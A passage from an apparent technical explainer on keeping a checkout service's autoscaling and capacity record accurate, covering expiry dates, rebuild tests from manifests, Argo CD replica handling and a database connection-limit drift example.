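| Values for a rebuild | 11 copies with 0.9 cores each |
| Expiry date | 28 February 2027, or earlier if the shop changes the machines, the tuner or the database's connection limit |

The limits are narrower than either controller would need by itself, so that every combination they allow provides enough processor capacity for a sale and stays within the 300 connections. The drawback is that the shop must run at least 6.4 cores all night.

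The current values are a snapshot that will soon be out of date, so an engineer would use them to understand the evidence, not to check for drift. The autoscaler can go to 9 or 13 copies without anyone updating the record.

On the expiry date, an engineer should repeat the load test, then renew or correct the record. Expiry shouldn't trigger an automatic change to the service, because returning to 4 copies with 0.5 cores at midnight could cause an outage.

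### Rebuilding the service from the record

A good way to test a document is to rebuild the system from it. *A Method to Automatically Extract a Network Device Configuration Model* (2025) describes such a test for a network. One program built a model from 1,102 values it extracted from the devices' configurations, and another used the model to generate the commands for setting up the devices. The rebuild showed that 10 settings for access lists (rules about which traffic to allow) were missing.

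The shop could test its record on a spare cluster by deploying the service from its files and replaying the traffic from a sale. If the record is only a wiki page, the test fails immediately because the deployment tool reads the old manifest and starts 4 copies with 0.5 cores. So the engineers have to put the rebuild values and the autoscaler's limits into the files that the tool reads.

This means the manifest still states how many copies to run, even though an autoscaler controls that number. Alibaba Cloud's *Prevent Argo CD from overwriting HPA replica counts* recommends leaving the number out for applications that have one copy by default, but warns that this breaks the default for those that have several. For those, it advises telling Argo CD to ignore differences in the number. If the shop also turns on the option that keeps the live number during later deployments, Argo CD will use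 the 11 in the manifest only for a rebuild.

On the second attempt, the service starts with 11 copies and 9.9 cores. Traffic that needs 5.9 cores keeps them about 60 percent busy, so the autoscaler changes nothing. If the rebuild happened at four in the morning, when traffic needed only 1 core, the service would start with more copies than it needed, and the autoscaler would reduce them to the minimum of 8 after about five minutes. The shop would pay for a few minutes of extra capacity, but it could lose orders if the service started too small during a sale.

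The result is less reassuring if the spare cluster has different machines. Suppose its processors are 20 percent slower, so the same traffic needs about 7.4 cores. The 11 copies are then about 75 percent busy, and the autoscaler raises the number to 14, which is still within the limits. But the smallest permitted combination, 6.4 cores, would no longer be enough for a sale, so it was correct for the record to expire when the machines changed.

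The record also leaves out the results of the size tuner's trials. Unless the shop has saved them elsewhere, the tuner starts again from 0.9 cores and may repeat finished experiments on customers.

A rebuild can also expose an error in another service's files. Suppose the shop approved raising the database's connection limit from 200 to 300 in October, but an engineer made the change only on the live database. If a test rebuilds only the checkout service, the service would connect to the live database and the test would pass. If the shop rebuilds both, the database comes back with a limit of 200. The 11 copies of the checkout service need 220 connections, so some can't connect, even though every value in the checkout service's files is correct.
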